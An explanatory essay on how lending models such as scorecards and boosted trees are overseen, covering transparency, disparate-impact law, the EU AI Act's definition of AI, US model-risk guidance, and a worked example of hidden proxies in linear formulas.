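# Should AI oversight depend on the type of model or on how its decisions turn out? The evidence from lending

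## How a lending model decides, and what it means to oversee one

Credit scoring means estimating, from a person's financial record, how likely that person is to fall behind on a loan. Lenders have long used scorecards, which give points for each characteristic of the applicant and add them up. Poretschkin (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, describes scorecards as still common in consumer lending and accepted by regulators. Boosted trees, a machine-learning technique, add up the outputs of so many small decision trees that nobody can realistically work through the sum by hand. Regulators and researchers disagree about whether this difficulty should bring heavier duties, such as more documentation, testing or outside review.

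Suppose two lenders refuse the same applicant for the same loan, one using a scorecard and the other using boosted trees. An examiner can check the scorecard's arithmetic in a minute but cannot do the same for the trees. Checking the arithmetic doesn't show whether the refusal was sensible, though, or whether the lender turns away one group of people more often than it has reason to. Whether the boosted-tree lender should face heavier duties depends on how useful that check is for oversight.

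### A scorecard with three characteristics

Poretschkin built two scorecards from a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers, with default meaning a payment more than 90 days overdue. Three characteristics from one of them make a usable miniature:

| Characteristic | Points |
|---|---|
| Payments 30–59 days late in the past two years | none: +8; one: −14; two or more: −29 |
| Monthly income | up to 3,000: −3; to 5,000: −2; to 7,000: 0; to 10,000: +2; above: +5 |
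| Share of card limits in use | up to 10%: +26; to 30%: +16; to 60%: 0; to 90%: −15; above: −27 |

Every applicant starts at 600. Suppose a woman earns 4,200 a month, has one late payment, and owes 70 percent of her combined card limit (3,500 of 5,000). Her score is 600 − 14 − 2 − 15 = 569. If the cutoff is 590 (an invented figure), the lender refuses her. Every additional 20 points doubles the odds of repayment, so at 31 points below 600, her odds are about a third of those of someone who scores 600.

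The points come from a logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of inputs and converts it into a probability. With p as the probability of repayment, the model is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

Each x is the "weight of evidence" of the band the applicant falls into, which is the logarithm of the band's share of all repayers divided by its share of all defaulters. In one preliminary grouping of Poretschkin's data, the band of incomes between 2,692 and 4,000 contained 13.3 percent of repayers and 18.6 percent of defaulters, so its weight of evidence is ln(0.133/0.186), or −0.34. The developer fits the model by finding the weights w that make the recorded repayments and defaults most probable. To get points, the developer multiplies each w times x by 20/ln 2, about 28.9, and rounds. Two or more late payments have a weight of evidence of −1.895, which a w of about 0.53 converts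 to the −29 points on the card. The constant b sets the odds that a score of 600 represents. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) notes that anyone can then add up a customer's score by hand.

The scorecard is easy to inspect because each characteristic is scored separately. Using 70 percent of one's credit card limits lowers the score by 15 points, regardless of the rest of the record.

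### Boosted trees, neural networks and language models

A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no questions ("more than 60 percent of card limits in use?", then "any late payments?") that ends in a number. To boost trees, software fits one small tree, measures the remaining errors, fits another tree to reduce them, and repeats, often for hundreds of rounds. The prediction is the sum of all the trees' numbers, converted into a probability. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) studied a lender whose boosted trees drew on more than 500 characteristics of over 200,000 borrowers.

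*Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) points out that each tree can combine several characteristics, which makes it hard to gauge what any one of them contributed. Heavy card use may count a lot against an applicant with late payments but hardly at all against one without. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) proposes replacing the missing points with a comparison of the log-odds of default with and without a given block of information, holding the rest of the record fixed. If card information raises the default probability from 10 to 20 percent, the odds go from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25, and the block supplies ln 2.25 = 0.81 units of evidence. This figure applies only to applicants with that particular record, and it doesn't predict what would happen if the applicant paid the balance down.

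A neural network passes the inputs through layers of weighted sums and simple curves. Its final calculation therefore uses intermediate quantities that no developer chose or named. A language model is a very large neural network trained on text, and a lender could give it an application in words and ask for a recommendation. Poretschkin grades these techniques by how much the data determine. In plain logistic regression, the data determine only the weights. In a decision tree, they also determine the structure, and in neural networks and language models, they shape the quantities used in the calculation.

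However, the name of a technique does not always show whether a person can read the model. In *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores*, Georgantas and Richiardi (2026) used boosting to produce point scores meant to be calculated by hand. On classification tasks, these scores needed 60 percent fewer rules on average than those of AutoScore, a regression-based tool. A logistic regression, meanwhile, can have several hundred inputs.

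### What "transparent" runs together

People call a model transparent when they can read its formula, have access to it, or can predict what it will do in use. A model can easily meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

US courts use a tool called COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, and its owner keeps the formula secret. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) judges from the tool's documentation that a person could probably interpret the formula if the company disclosed it. By contrast, an examiner who receives a lender's complete file of boosted trees has the whole model but can't readily interpret it.

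Foresight is harder to achieve than either. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Zachary Lipton (2016) observes that FICO, the US credit-score company, trains its models with logistic regression and cites interpretability as a reason, yet borrowers can raise their scores without becoming better able to repay. The miniature scorecard has the same weakness. If the refused applicant persuades her bank to lift her card limits from 5,000 to 12,000, her 3,500 of debt falls to 29 percent of the limit, and she gains 31 points and passes with a score of 600. The card contains every number needed to predict this, but it doesn't show how many applicants will do the same or how that will affect the lender's losses.

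Lipton also recounts a hospital model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than those without it. The pattern in the data was real, because doctors had treated the patients with asthma more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that kept them alive. Someone who read the rule might well have caught this, but only if they knew how hospitals treated these patients, which was not in the formula.

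"Transparent model" is best kept for the narrow sense, a model whose full formula a person can read.

### What an overseer has to be able to do

Oversight means that a responsible person or body can find faults in a model's decisions, explain them, and correct or stop them, and that the people affected can challenge those decisions. Disclosure alone is far from enough. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) draws on earlier work that divides accountability into someone who supplies information, a forum that judges it, and consequences that follow. If the lender's own engineers supply the information, judge it, and decide the consequences, nobody outside can force a change.

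Errors often come from the data rather than the formula. Rudin notes that COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs and that, if clerks mistype 1 percent of them, over half of all assessments will contain an error. If errors are independent, the share is about 73 percent with 130 inputs and 3 percent for a scorecard with three. Small models have this advantage because they use fewer inputs. A logistic regression with 130 hand-typed inputs would be as prone to these errors as COMPAS.

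A US lender that turns down an applicant must by law give the specific principal reasons in an adverse action notice. *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency in charge of the rule, requires the reasons to match the factors the lender actually scored. It says that the lender need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant, and that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. It accepts several ways of choosing the reasons. For example, the lender can pick the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for people who scored at or just above the cutoff, or below the average for all applicants.

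Suppose people near the cutoff average −2 points for late payments, 0 for income and −6 for card use. The refused applicant scores 12, 2 and 9 points below those averages, so late payments are the main reason for her refusal. If the lender instead compares her with all applicants, who average +4, 0 and +8, she is 18, 2 and 23 points below, and card use becomes the main reason. Both calculations are acceptable, so the lender has some choice about what to call the main reason even when its formula is fully readable. The boosted-tree lender has the same choice, but it must also estimate what each factor contributed, and that estimate can be wrong.

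Whether an applicant can correct or challenge a decision depends less on the formula than on who has the authority to change it. An applicant who can show that a late payment was a bank's mistake needs somebody who will accept the evidence and rescore her. Lipton similarly says that explanations should rest on claims a person could show to be false, and that there should be some way to change the decision when someone does. He found little published work on interpretability that addressed this.

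### Unequal treatment and disparate impact

Discrimination is the main concern in lending law, and it takes two forms. One is unequal treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. A scorecard that deducted ten points from women would be a clear example, and anyone who could read the scorecard would see it.

Disparate impact occurs when a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification. The three-characteristic scorecard does not mention race. But if members of one group run close to their credit card limits more often, they will lose those 15 or 27 points more often, and the lender might approve 70 of every 100 applicants from one group and 50 of every 100 from another. The gap does not prove a violation by itself. The lender can answer that card use predicts repayment, and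 the question is then whether another model would serve the lender about as well with a smaller gap. An overseer cannot find the approval rates by reading the scorecard, and needs applicants' records and some way of knowing or estimating who belongs to which group.

US lending rules called the test for this the effects test. In April 2026, the CFPB removed it from the regulation and declared that the federal credit-discrimination statute does not recognise disparate-impact liability (*12 CFR Part 1002*). *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports a court challenge to the change that October. An overseer can still measure the gap, whatever the courts decide about liability.

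### Technique, impact or tested behaviour

A rule-maker who wants to set heavier duties for some models than for others can sort them by technique, impact or tested behaviour. Sorting by technique means going by the model class, so a lender using boosted trees does more paperwork than one using a scorecard. Sorting by impact means going by how much is at stake for people, so a model that decides mortgages ranks above one that decides who gets a reminder email, whatever formula either uses. ("Impact" here has its ordinary meaning and does not imply disparate impact.) Sorting by tested behaviour means running each model on real or simulated applicants and measuring its errors and the gaps between groups.

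Impact and tested behaviour both concern decisions rather than formulas, but they are assessed differently. A regulator can judge the stakes of mortgage lending before anyone has built a model, while tested behaviour requires a working model and can change when the mix of applicants changes. Two mortgage models have the same impact, but one may refuse reliable borrowers at twice the other's rate. Existing law mixes the bases for oversight. The EU's AI Act, for instance, lists credit scoring as a high-risk use but covers only AI systems, and Poretschkin finds it unclear whether plain logistic regression counts as one.

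Blattner and colleagues describe the regulator's choice as an economic trade-off. She can limit lenders to functions simple enough to understand completely, or she can allow complex ones and inspect a simplified description of each, ideally one focused on the particular harm she fears. Allowing complex functions preserves more predictive accuracy, but she doesn't see some of the model's behaviour, whereas she would fully understand a simple model.

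### Rudin's case and Lipton's doubt

Rudin argues for using readable models for all high-stakes decisions. She calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, and writes that complex and simple methods often perform about equally well when the data is structured and the inputs are meaningful. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from interpreting the results, finding mistakes in the data and fixing them.

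She is equally critical of keeping a complex model and attaching a separate explanation. An explanation that matched the model perfectly would be equivalent to it, making the original unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and nobody knows which. She suggests a possible mandate that would bar organisations from using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs as well. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are.

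Her best-known example is a three-line rule that predicts arrest within two years about as accurately as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. The rule explicitly uses sex, which US law forbids lenders to discriminate on, so anyone reading a credit model built this way could see the legal problem. That counts in favour of readability, though explicit use of sex is an easy fault to spot.

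Lipton doubts that linear models, which include logistic regression, deserve their reputation for being interpretable. "Interpretable" might mean that a person can step through the whole calculation in reasonable time, that each input and weight has an intuitive meaning, or that the training procedure is well understood. Linear models meet the third standard, because training provably reaches a unique solution. But a person can't step through a model with hundreds of inputs in reasonable time, and when features are heavily engineered (computed from raw data), the individual weights lose much of their intuitive meaning. Even an intuitive weight can be misleading, because the association between, for example, flu risk and vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age or infancy.

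*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) partly answers him. It ranks model classes by how much computation it takes to answer questions about why a model classified a case as it did. On the standard but unproved assumption that P ≠ NP, these questions are strictly easier to answer for linear and tree-based models than for neural networks. The result for tree-based models applies to single trees, not to boosted models that add up hundreds of them. The ranking also measures only computation, not how well a loan examiner would understand the model.

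Rudin's and Lipton's views are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Rudin holds that interpretability depends on the domain and usually wants few inputs with plain meanings, and Lipton would grant that the three-characteristic card passes all his tests. They disagree about what a rule-maker may infer from the words "logistic regression" alone. Lipton is more convincing on this point, because the term doesn't specify how many inputs a model has or what they mean. Rudin's more important claim is that people can detect and debate bias much more easily in an interpretable model. She supports it with argument and with cases like the New York project, where the people reading the model had built it and so began with much more knowledge of it than an outside examiner would have.

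## What current rules make the level of oversight depend on

EU and US rules differ in how much the oversight of a lending model depends on its technique. The EU's AI Act classifies systems by use, but it covers only systems that qualify as AI, and logistic regression is a borderline case. US bank regulators consider both a model's complexity and its importance to the bank. US credit-discrimination law applies regardless of technique. Since July 2026, the federal regulation has covered only intentional discrimination, whereas before then it also covered unjustified discriminatory effects.

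### The two conditions in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, bans a few practices and applies most of its requirements to "high-risk" systems. A credit model is high-risk if it is an AI system as Article 3 defines the term and its intended purpose appears in Annex III, a closed list of uses. Point 5(b) of that annex lists evaluating people's creditworthiness and establishing their credit score, with an exception for detecting financial fraud.

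The condition about purpose applies whatever technique a system uses. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which went out for consultation in May, calls the intended purpose "the only relevant determinant" of whether Annex III applies. Having a loan officer review every score makes no difference. The Commission's reason is that a score often decides who gets access to essential services, and it names discrimination as a particular danger. The three-characteristic scorecard does almost the same thing as one of the Commission's examples of a high-risk system, which turns payment behaviour and income into a number that supports decisions on consumer credit or mortgages.

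Some of the distinctions based on use are narrow. Point 5(b) does not cover a system that only sets interest rates, even if it relies on a credit score, but it does cover a system that scores and prices in one process. It does not cover scoring people for premium credit cards or holiday loans, because the Commission does not count these as essential services. Scoring a company on its balance sheet is also outside it. The same formula can therefore be high-risk for one loan and not for another. An examiner can at least apply these distinctions without inspecting the model.

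The Act also lets providers exempt systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks. This exemption never applies to systems that profile people, and scoring a person's finances counts as profiling under EU data-protection law.

### Is logistic regression AI?

The definition of an AI system depends partly on technique. Article 3 defines it as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), dated 29 July, treat inference as the essential difference between AI and other software. The Commission takes "infers how" to refer to the building phase, when developers use techniques such as machine learning. Its example of supervised learning is a spam filter that learns from emails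 people have labelled as spam or not spam. A developer does the same kind of thing when fitting a scorecard to borrowers labelled as repayers or defaulters.

On this account a fitted scorecard is AI, but the guidelines exclude several kinds of system that infer only "in a narrow manner". Paragraph 42 excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation, or that speed up and approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". The Commission accepts that such models can infer, but holds that they do not go beyond "basic data processing". It adds that a system's established use over many years could be a sign of this.

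Lawyers can read the paragraph broadly or narrowly. On the broad reading, logistic regression itself falls outside the definition. The sentence about long use fits credit scorecards well, and it would be odd to exclude software that approximates a logistic regression while covering the regression. On the narrow reading, the paragraph excludes only tools that help such methods run faster, so the definition still covers a regression that scores people.

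The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) argued for the narrow reading in February 2025, when the Commission first released the text. ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) bases the argument on paragraph 45, which contrasts adjustments that make a system compute more efficiently with adjustments to its decision-making model. Using logistic regression to decide who qualifies for a benefit or service involves adjusting the decision-making model. The Commission's examples also support this reading, since they are machine learning that speeds up physics simulations of the atmosphere and software that allocates satellite bandwidth, neither of which makes decisions about people.

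Paragraph 46 also supports the narrow reading, because it defines basic data processing as following fixed, human-programmed rules with no "learning, reasoning or modelling" at any stage of a system's life. A fitted scorecard doesn't meet that definition, since its developer learned the weights from data. The broad reading therefore makes the Commission contradict its own definition a few paragraphs later. But the narrow reading doesn't explain why the Commission chose logistic regression as its example.

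ICCL also calls the "many years" reasoning bizarre, arguing that how long a system has been in use should be irrelevant. Long use is some evidence that bankers and supervisors know a method's typical faults, but not that a particular lender's model has sensible inputs or treats applicants properly. The Commission also leaves it unclear whether the technique or the individual system has to be old. Neural networks are decades old, so they could also meet an age test for techniques. If the test applies to individual systems, a lender could strengthen its claim to exclusion by leaving an outdated scorecard in place.

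Paragraph 49 excludes every system whose performance "can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", even if the system uses machine learning. The Commission's examples are very simple, such as predicting a share price from its historical average or tomorrow's temperature from last week's. The equivalent in lending would be to predict the average default rate for every applicant, and a scorecard does better than that. But the Commission doesn't define a "basic statistical learning rule". If logistic regression counts as one, the exclusion would also cover any boosted-tree model that predicts no better than a logistic regression, and Rudin holds that such ties are common. A lender could then exempt an opaque model from the Act by showing that it predicts no better than logistic regression. The wording allows this, though the Commission probably didn't intend it.

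The guidelines also seem inconsistent about whether technique should matter. According to paragraph 19, autonomy in the definition refers to a system's ability to interact with its environment "rather than a choice of a specific technique" or model architecture. According to paragraph 61, the decision on whether a system meets the definition should rest on "the specific architecture and functionality of a given system". The two are compatible if paragraph 19 covers only autonomy and paragraph 61 covers the definition as a whole. Technique would then be irrelevant to autonomy but could still decide whether a system meets another part of the definition.

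This gives lenders little certainty. The Commission rules out automatic determinations and exhaustive lists, and its guidelines are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the definition authoritatively.

### The campaign to exclude regression

Banks had wanted a clear exclusion from the start. The European Banking Federation's *Joint Industry Statement on AI Definition* (2024) cited the European Central Bank for the view that credit models built on simple techniques, such as logistic regression or decision trees, are not risky when people supervise them. But Bertuzzi (2024), in *Inside the financial sector's uphill battle to escape the EU's AI Act*, reported that the Commission had told member states it considered regression techniques to be AI. Two months later, Bertuzzi (2025), in *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of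 AI system*, reported that a dispute between Commission departments over whether the Act should cover logistic regression had delayed the guidelines. That dispute may well explain the awkward wording of paragraph 42.

The paragraph didn't fully reassure the industry. The Luxembourg bankers' association, ABBL, still describes the definition as a major source of uncertainty and wants the Act to exclude linear and logistic regression explicitly. Bank supervisors were also unsure. In November, four months after the July guidelines, Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) wrote in *AI's impact on banking* that there was "no clarity yet" on whether logistic regression is AI under the Act. They had held workshops with 13 banks that use AI, which mainly used tree-based models for credit scoring.

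In a formal opinion on proposed amendments to the Act in March 2026, the European Central Bank (2026) recommended removing generalised linear models, the family that includes linear and logistic regression, from the high-risk category when banks use them for credit scoring. It argued that a limited and stable set of parameters fully explains how such a model works, and that standard statistical tools can measure each parameter's influence. It also argued that the Act's heavier duties exist mainly to deal with black boxes, and that applying them to regression would add costs without materially reducing risk, particularly as banks already face extensive supervision. The exclusion would not cover a regression that forms part of a more complex AI system.

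This is a clear official argument for setting oversight by technique, but it depends on opacity being the reason for the duties. The Commission says it listed credit scoring because of concerns about access to essential services and discrimination, and a model with a readable formula can cause problems with both. A logistic regression with several hundred inputs also doesn't have a "limited" set of parameters in any sense that would help an examiner. Existing bank supervision doesn't fill the gap. The ECB acknowledges in the same opinion that its mandate is the safety and soundness of banks, and that banking supervisors generally will not or cannot pursue breaches of the AI Act. The ECB's point about proportionality is stronger, because paperwork designed to make sense of 500 interacting characteristics would be largely wasted on a scorecard with three.

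Lawmakers did not add the exclusion to Annex III, where the ECB had suggested it could go. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) did postpone the high-risk rules for the uses in Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A private lender's system already in service by then comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. Lenders periodically refit scorecards as borrowers and economic conditions change, and the article containing this rule doesn't specify whether new weights on the same characteristics would count as a significant change.

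### Complexity and materiality in US bank guidance

US bank regulators also consider technique, but as one factor among several. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their 2011 guidance on how banks should manage models. The new text is the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2).

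The guidance defines a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. This definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and rule-based processes with no such theory behind them. The agencies also leave out generative AI, which includes language models, and agentic AI, which can carry out tasks by itself. They call both "novel and rapidly evolving" and tell banks to rely on their own risk management for anything the guidance doesn't cover. A bank that asks a language model to recommend which loan applications to refuse therefore gets less specific guidance than one that uses logistic regression.

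The scorecard is close to the lower limit of what the guidance covers. A clerk can add up its points in a spreadsheet, but the points come from a statistical model fitted to data. The agencies state that their principles apply to "traditional statistical and quantitative models", so the scorecard almost certainly falls within the guidance. A manager's rule to refuse anyone with two or more late payments would not, even if it turned away many reliable borrowers.

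For models within its scope, the guidance combines several factors:

- **Inherent risk** depends on the model's assumptions, complexity, inputs and data. It rises with complexity.
- **Exposure** is how much the model's output matters to the bank's business decisions, which the bank can measure by, for example, the size of the loan portfolio.
- **Purpose** is what the bank uses the model for. Models that help it meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks rank higher.

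Exposure and purpose together determine materiality. A more material model calls for more rigorous oversight, while for an immaterial one, recording that it exists and monitoring its performance may be enough. Suppose a bank uses a scorecard for an $8 billion credit card portfolio and tries out boosted trees on $20 million of car loans. The trees have the higher inherent risk, but the scorecard is much more material. The agencies give no formula for weighing inherent risk against materiality, so the bank has to use its own judgement and could reasonably spend more effort on the scorecard.

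The agencies define model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", and the definition doesn't mention harm to applicants. Suppose the scorecard wrongly refuses 1,000 people who would have repaid, and each loan would have earned the bank $400. The bank loses $400,000, a trivial sum for an $8 billion portfolio, while 1,000 people go without credit. If most of them belong to one racial group, the bank's lost earnings are still $400,000. Discrimination affects the calculation only if the bank expects it to lead to lawsuits, penalties or lost business.

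The guidance calls for banks to compare a model's predictions with what later happened, and to adjust or rebuild a model whose errors persist. This can show that a scorecard underestimates defaults among the people the bank accepted, but it can't directly show that the bank refused people who would have repaid, because refused applicants have no repayment record with the bank. Comparing approval rates between groups would need different data, and SR 26-2 doesn't call for that comparison.

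The guidance also has little force. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they state that ignoring it will not in itself lead to supervisory criticism. They can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor model management. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change to national banks, also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models. The appendix to that 1997 guidance covered legal compliance as well as financial soundness. The agencies plan to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

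### Federal credit law without the effects test

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act protects applicants more directly, by forbidding lenders of every kind and size to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex, age or religion. The CFPB implements it through Regulation B, which from 1977 referred to the effects test that Congress had intended to carry over from employment law. Under the official commentary, a practice with a disparate impact could be illegal unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably achieve as well by less disparate means. The test did not require proof of intent, and it applied equally to scorecards, neural networks and loan officers' habits.

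The CFPB's April 2026 rule removing the test has been in force since 21 July. Unequal treatment remains illegal, as the law firm Cooley explains in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Lenders also may not use neutral criteria as proxies if they chose or applied them to favour or disadvantage people because of a protected characteristic.

The change means an overseer has to find out why a lender chose a characteristic. Suppose the scorecard's deduction for heavy card use widens the gap in approval rates between two racial groups. The lender broke the law if it included card use to keep one group out. But if it did so because card use predicts default, the CFPB now regards it as compliant, however wide the gap is and even if another model would predict equally well with a smaller one. An examiner couldn't tell which happened from the formula or a count of approvals, and would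 need emails, development records or testimony. When software selects from hundreds of candidate characteristics purely by predictive power, there may be no human reason for the choice.

The CFPB's main reason was the wording of the statute. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), quotes the agency as calling alignment with that wording "paramount" and giving less weight to people's reliance on the old interpretation. The rule also followed an April 2025 executive order that told federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. NCLC, an advocacy group that represents the plaintiffs in one of the lawsuits against the rule, objects that regulators and courts had consistently read the Act to cover disparate impact for 50 years, that Congress amended the Act several times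 without correcting them, and that a Senate report of the time endorsed the effects test.

Both sides have to deal with *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 Supreme Court decision that allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. The Court held that an anti-discrimination law covers such claims when its text refers to the consequences of actions as well as the actors' mindset, and when allowing the claims fits the law's purpose. The credit statute forbids creditors to discriminate "on the basis of" race and the other grounds. NCLC argues that in employment cases the Court had already read this kind of language to include effects. But the phrase doesn't mention consequences, so the text makes the CFPB's reading at least plausible. The legislative history and the long record of interpretation are better arguments against that reading than the text is.

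Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in the District of Columbia in the spring of 2026. It argues that the rule conflicts with the statute, that the CFPB allowed only 32 days for comments and answered them inadequately, that the agency's cost-benefit analysis was deficient, and that its acting director lacked authority. The Alliance did not ask for temporary relief, so the rule took effect on schedule. According to Rouzer, the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community development corporations filed the second lawsuit in federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October. Neither court appears to have ruled by early December.

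A ruling might not settle whether the statute covers disparate impact. A court could strike down the rule for a procedural fault without deciding that question. Even if the court upheld the rule, a rejected borrower could ask another court to interpret the statute differently, since the Supreme Court ended judges' deference to agency interpretations in 2024.

### Where disparate impact still counts

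The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims over home loans, including mortgages, second mortgages, home equity lines and home improvement loans. In January 2026, the federal housing department proposed repealing its own disparate-impact regulation, but the 2015 decision allowing these claims rests on the statute, which the department cannot repeal.

For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, disparate-impact claims rely mainly on state law. NCLC says California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York have strong statutes, though the grounds and types of credit they cover vary. New York's financial regulator reminded lenders by letter that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be illegal under state law. Massachusetts had already settled with the student lender Earnest under its own law in 2025.

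New Jersey has gone into the most detail. Its civil rights division adopted a disparate-impact rule in December 2025 that covers home lending, among other areas. The Mortgage Bankers Association challenged the rule in federal court on 3 September (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The association says state officials have named credit history and minimum income requirements as practices the rule covers, and have said that the rule's provisions on automated decision tools apply to lending.

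The association objects that the rule lets a challenger rely on national or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, and does not require the challenger to show that the gap is large or statistically meaningful. It also says that in housing and home lending, the business must prove that no less discriminatory way of reaching the same goal existed. It concludes that the safest course for a lender would be to take race into account, which federal law forbids. No judge had ruled on these claims when Romero reported them.

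If the association is right about the census figures, a lender could face a claim over a scorecard that approves the lender's own applicants at equal rates across groups, which would be a serious flaw in a rule about outcomes. The association's conclusion about race is less convincing, because a lender can compare several models' approval rates by group and then use one that never takes race as an input. The association also complains that members must now pay to check whether their underwriting and pricing produce uneven results. Supporters of disparate-impact law see those checks as a large part of its purpose, and lenders need them for both simple and complex models.

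### The example scorecard under each regime

Suppose a lender introduces the three-characteristic scorecard after 2 December 2027, and the rules have not changed since early December 2026. The duties under the AI Act are those in the 2024 text.

| Regime | Does it cover the scorecard? | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes on the narrow reading of paragraph 42; no on the broad one | Manage risks; examine the training data for bias; keep technical documents and logs; provide for human oversight; test accuracy; assess conformity and register the system; assess its effect on fundamental rights; explain decisions on request |
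| SR 26-2 | Yes, mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets | None enforceable. Good practice is to list the model, validate it before use, compare its predictions with later defaults and monitor it |
| Regulation B | Yes, for any US lender | Avoid intentional discrimination, including deliberate proxies; give specific reasons for refusals; keep application records, for 25 months in consumer lending |
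| Fair Housing Act | Only for home-related loans | Avoid intentional discrimination and unjustified disparate impact |
| New Jersey's rule | For home loans in the state | Justify disparities and, according to the mortgage bankers, prove that no less discriminatory option existed |

Any US lender would give the woman who scored 569 specific reasons for her refusal. In the EU, her right to an explanation under the AI Act would depend on how a court read paragraph 42, although data-protection and consumer-credit law would apply either way. A European bank would also avoid some duplicate work, because complying with certain banking rules counts as complying with some of the Act's requirements.

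If the lender replaced the scorecard with boosted trees, its duties under Regulation B, the Fair Housing Act and New Jersey's rule would stay the same. Under SR 26-2, the model's inherent risk would rise, and a bank would have reason to validate it more thoroughly. Nearly all doubt about whether the AI Act covers the model would disappear, and the Act's full list of duties would apply. If a manager had instead set the scorecard's points by hand, without a statistical model, the AI Act and SR 26-2 would probably no longer apply, even if the points were identical and the same woman was refused with the same score of 569.

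## What mathematics shows about proxies in simple formulas

An overseer who suspects discrimination usually has to look for proxies. Regulation B still forbids deliberate ones, and where disparate-impact law applies, a proxy often explains why one group's approval rate is lower. With a readable formula, the obvious method is to check whether each input stands in for race or sex. This sometimes works, as in student lending, where the default rate at an applicant's college can track race closely enough to raise suspicion by itself. But a weighted sum can also contain a proxy that can't be found by checking each input separately.

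### Two inputs that add up to group membership

Let Z be +1 for members of one group and −1 for members of another, with the two groups equally large, so that Z has a variance of 1. Let U be a trait that has nothing to do with group, with a variance of 3. A lender computes

score = X₁ + X₂ + X₃

where X₁ = Z + U, X₂ = Z − U, and X₃ is unrelated to the others and has a variance of 4. X₁ might be how much an applicant spends by card and X₂ how much they spend by bank transfer, with U as a preference for cards. The lender's file contains only the three X columns.

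All three weights are 1, so nothing in the formula looks odd. X₁ and X₂ each have a correlation of 0.5 with group membership, which is noticeable but far from perfect. When the lender adds them, U cancels and leaves 2Z, so the score equals 2Z + X₃. Members of the first group therefore get four more points than members of the second with the same X₃. A scorecard that used only X₃ and openly deducted four points from members of the second group would rank applicants in the same order.

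Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, provide definitions that catch this. For a linear model Ŷ = β₁X₁ + … + βₙXₙ, a component is any partial weighted sum of the model's terms:

P = α₁β₁X₁ + … + αₙβₙXₙ, with every α between 0 and 1

The α's can be fractions because half of one term plus all of another may track group membership better than any combination of whole terms. A component's association is its squared correlation with Z, or Cov(P, Z)² / (Var(P) Var(Z)). Its influence is Var(P) / Var(Ŷ). Influence is based on variance because, when an applicant's value of P is replaced with a random other person's, the expected squared change in the score is twice Var(P). A model has (ε, δ)-proxy use if some component has an association of at least ε and an influence of at least δ.

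| Component | Variance | Association with Z | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 4 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| X₂ | 4 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| X₃ | 4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| X₁ + X₂ | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Whole score | 8 | 0.5 | 1 |

An examiner can't tell from the formula alone whether it contains a proxy. Suppose X₂ were Z + V instead, where V is a separate trait with the same variance as U. The weights and each input's association with group would stay the same, but nothing would cancel, so the association of X₁ + X₂ with group would be 0.4 instead of 1. The two cases differ in how the inputs vary together, which an examiner can learn only from applicants' records.

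Anyone with those records and the group labels could also find the four-point gap by comparing average scores. Yeom and colleagues want a further test because equal averages can hide a fault. Someone could "repair" a racially biased model by lowering the risk scores of some members of the disadvantaged group until the averages matched, which would leave the other members as badly off as before. The model would still contain the proxy, and the search would find it.

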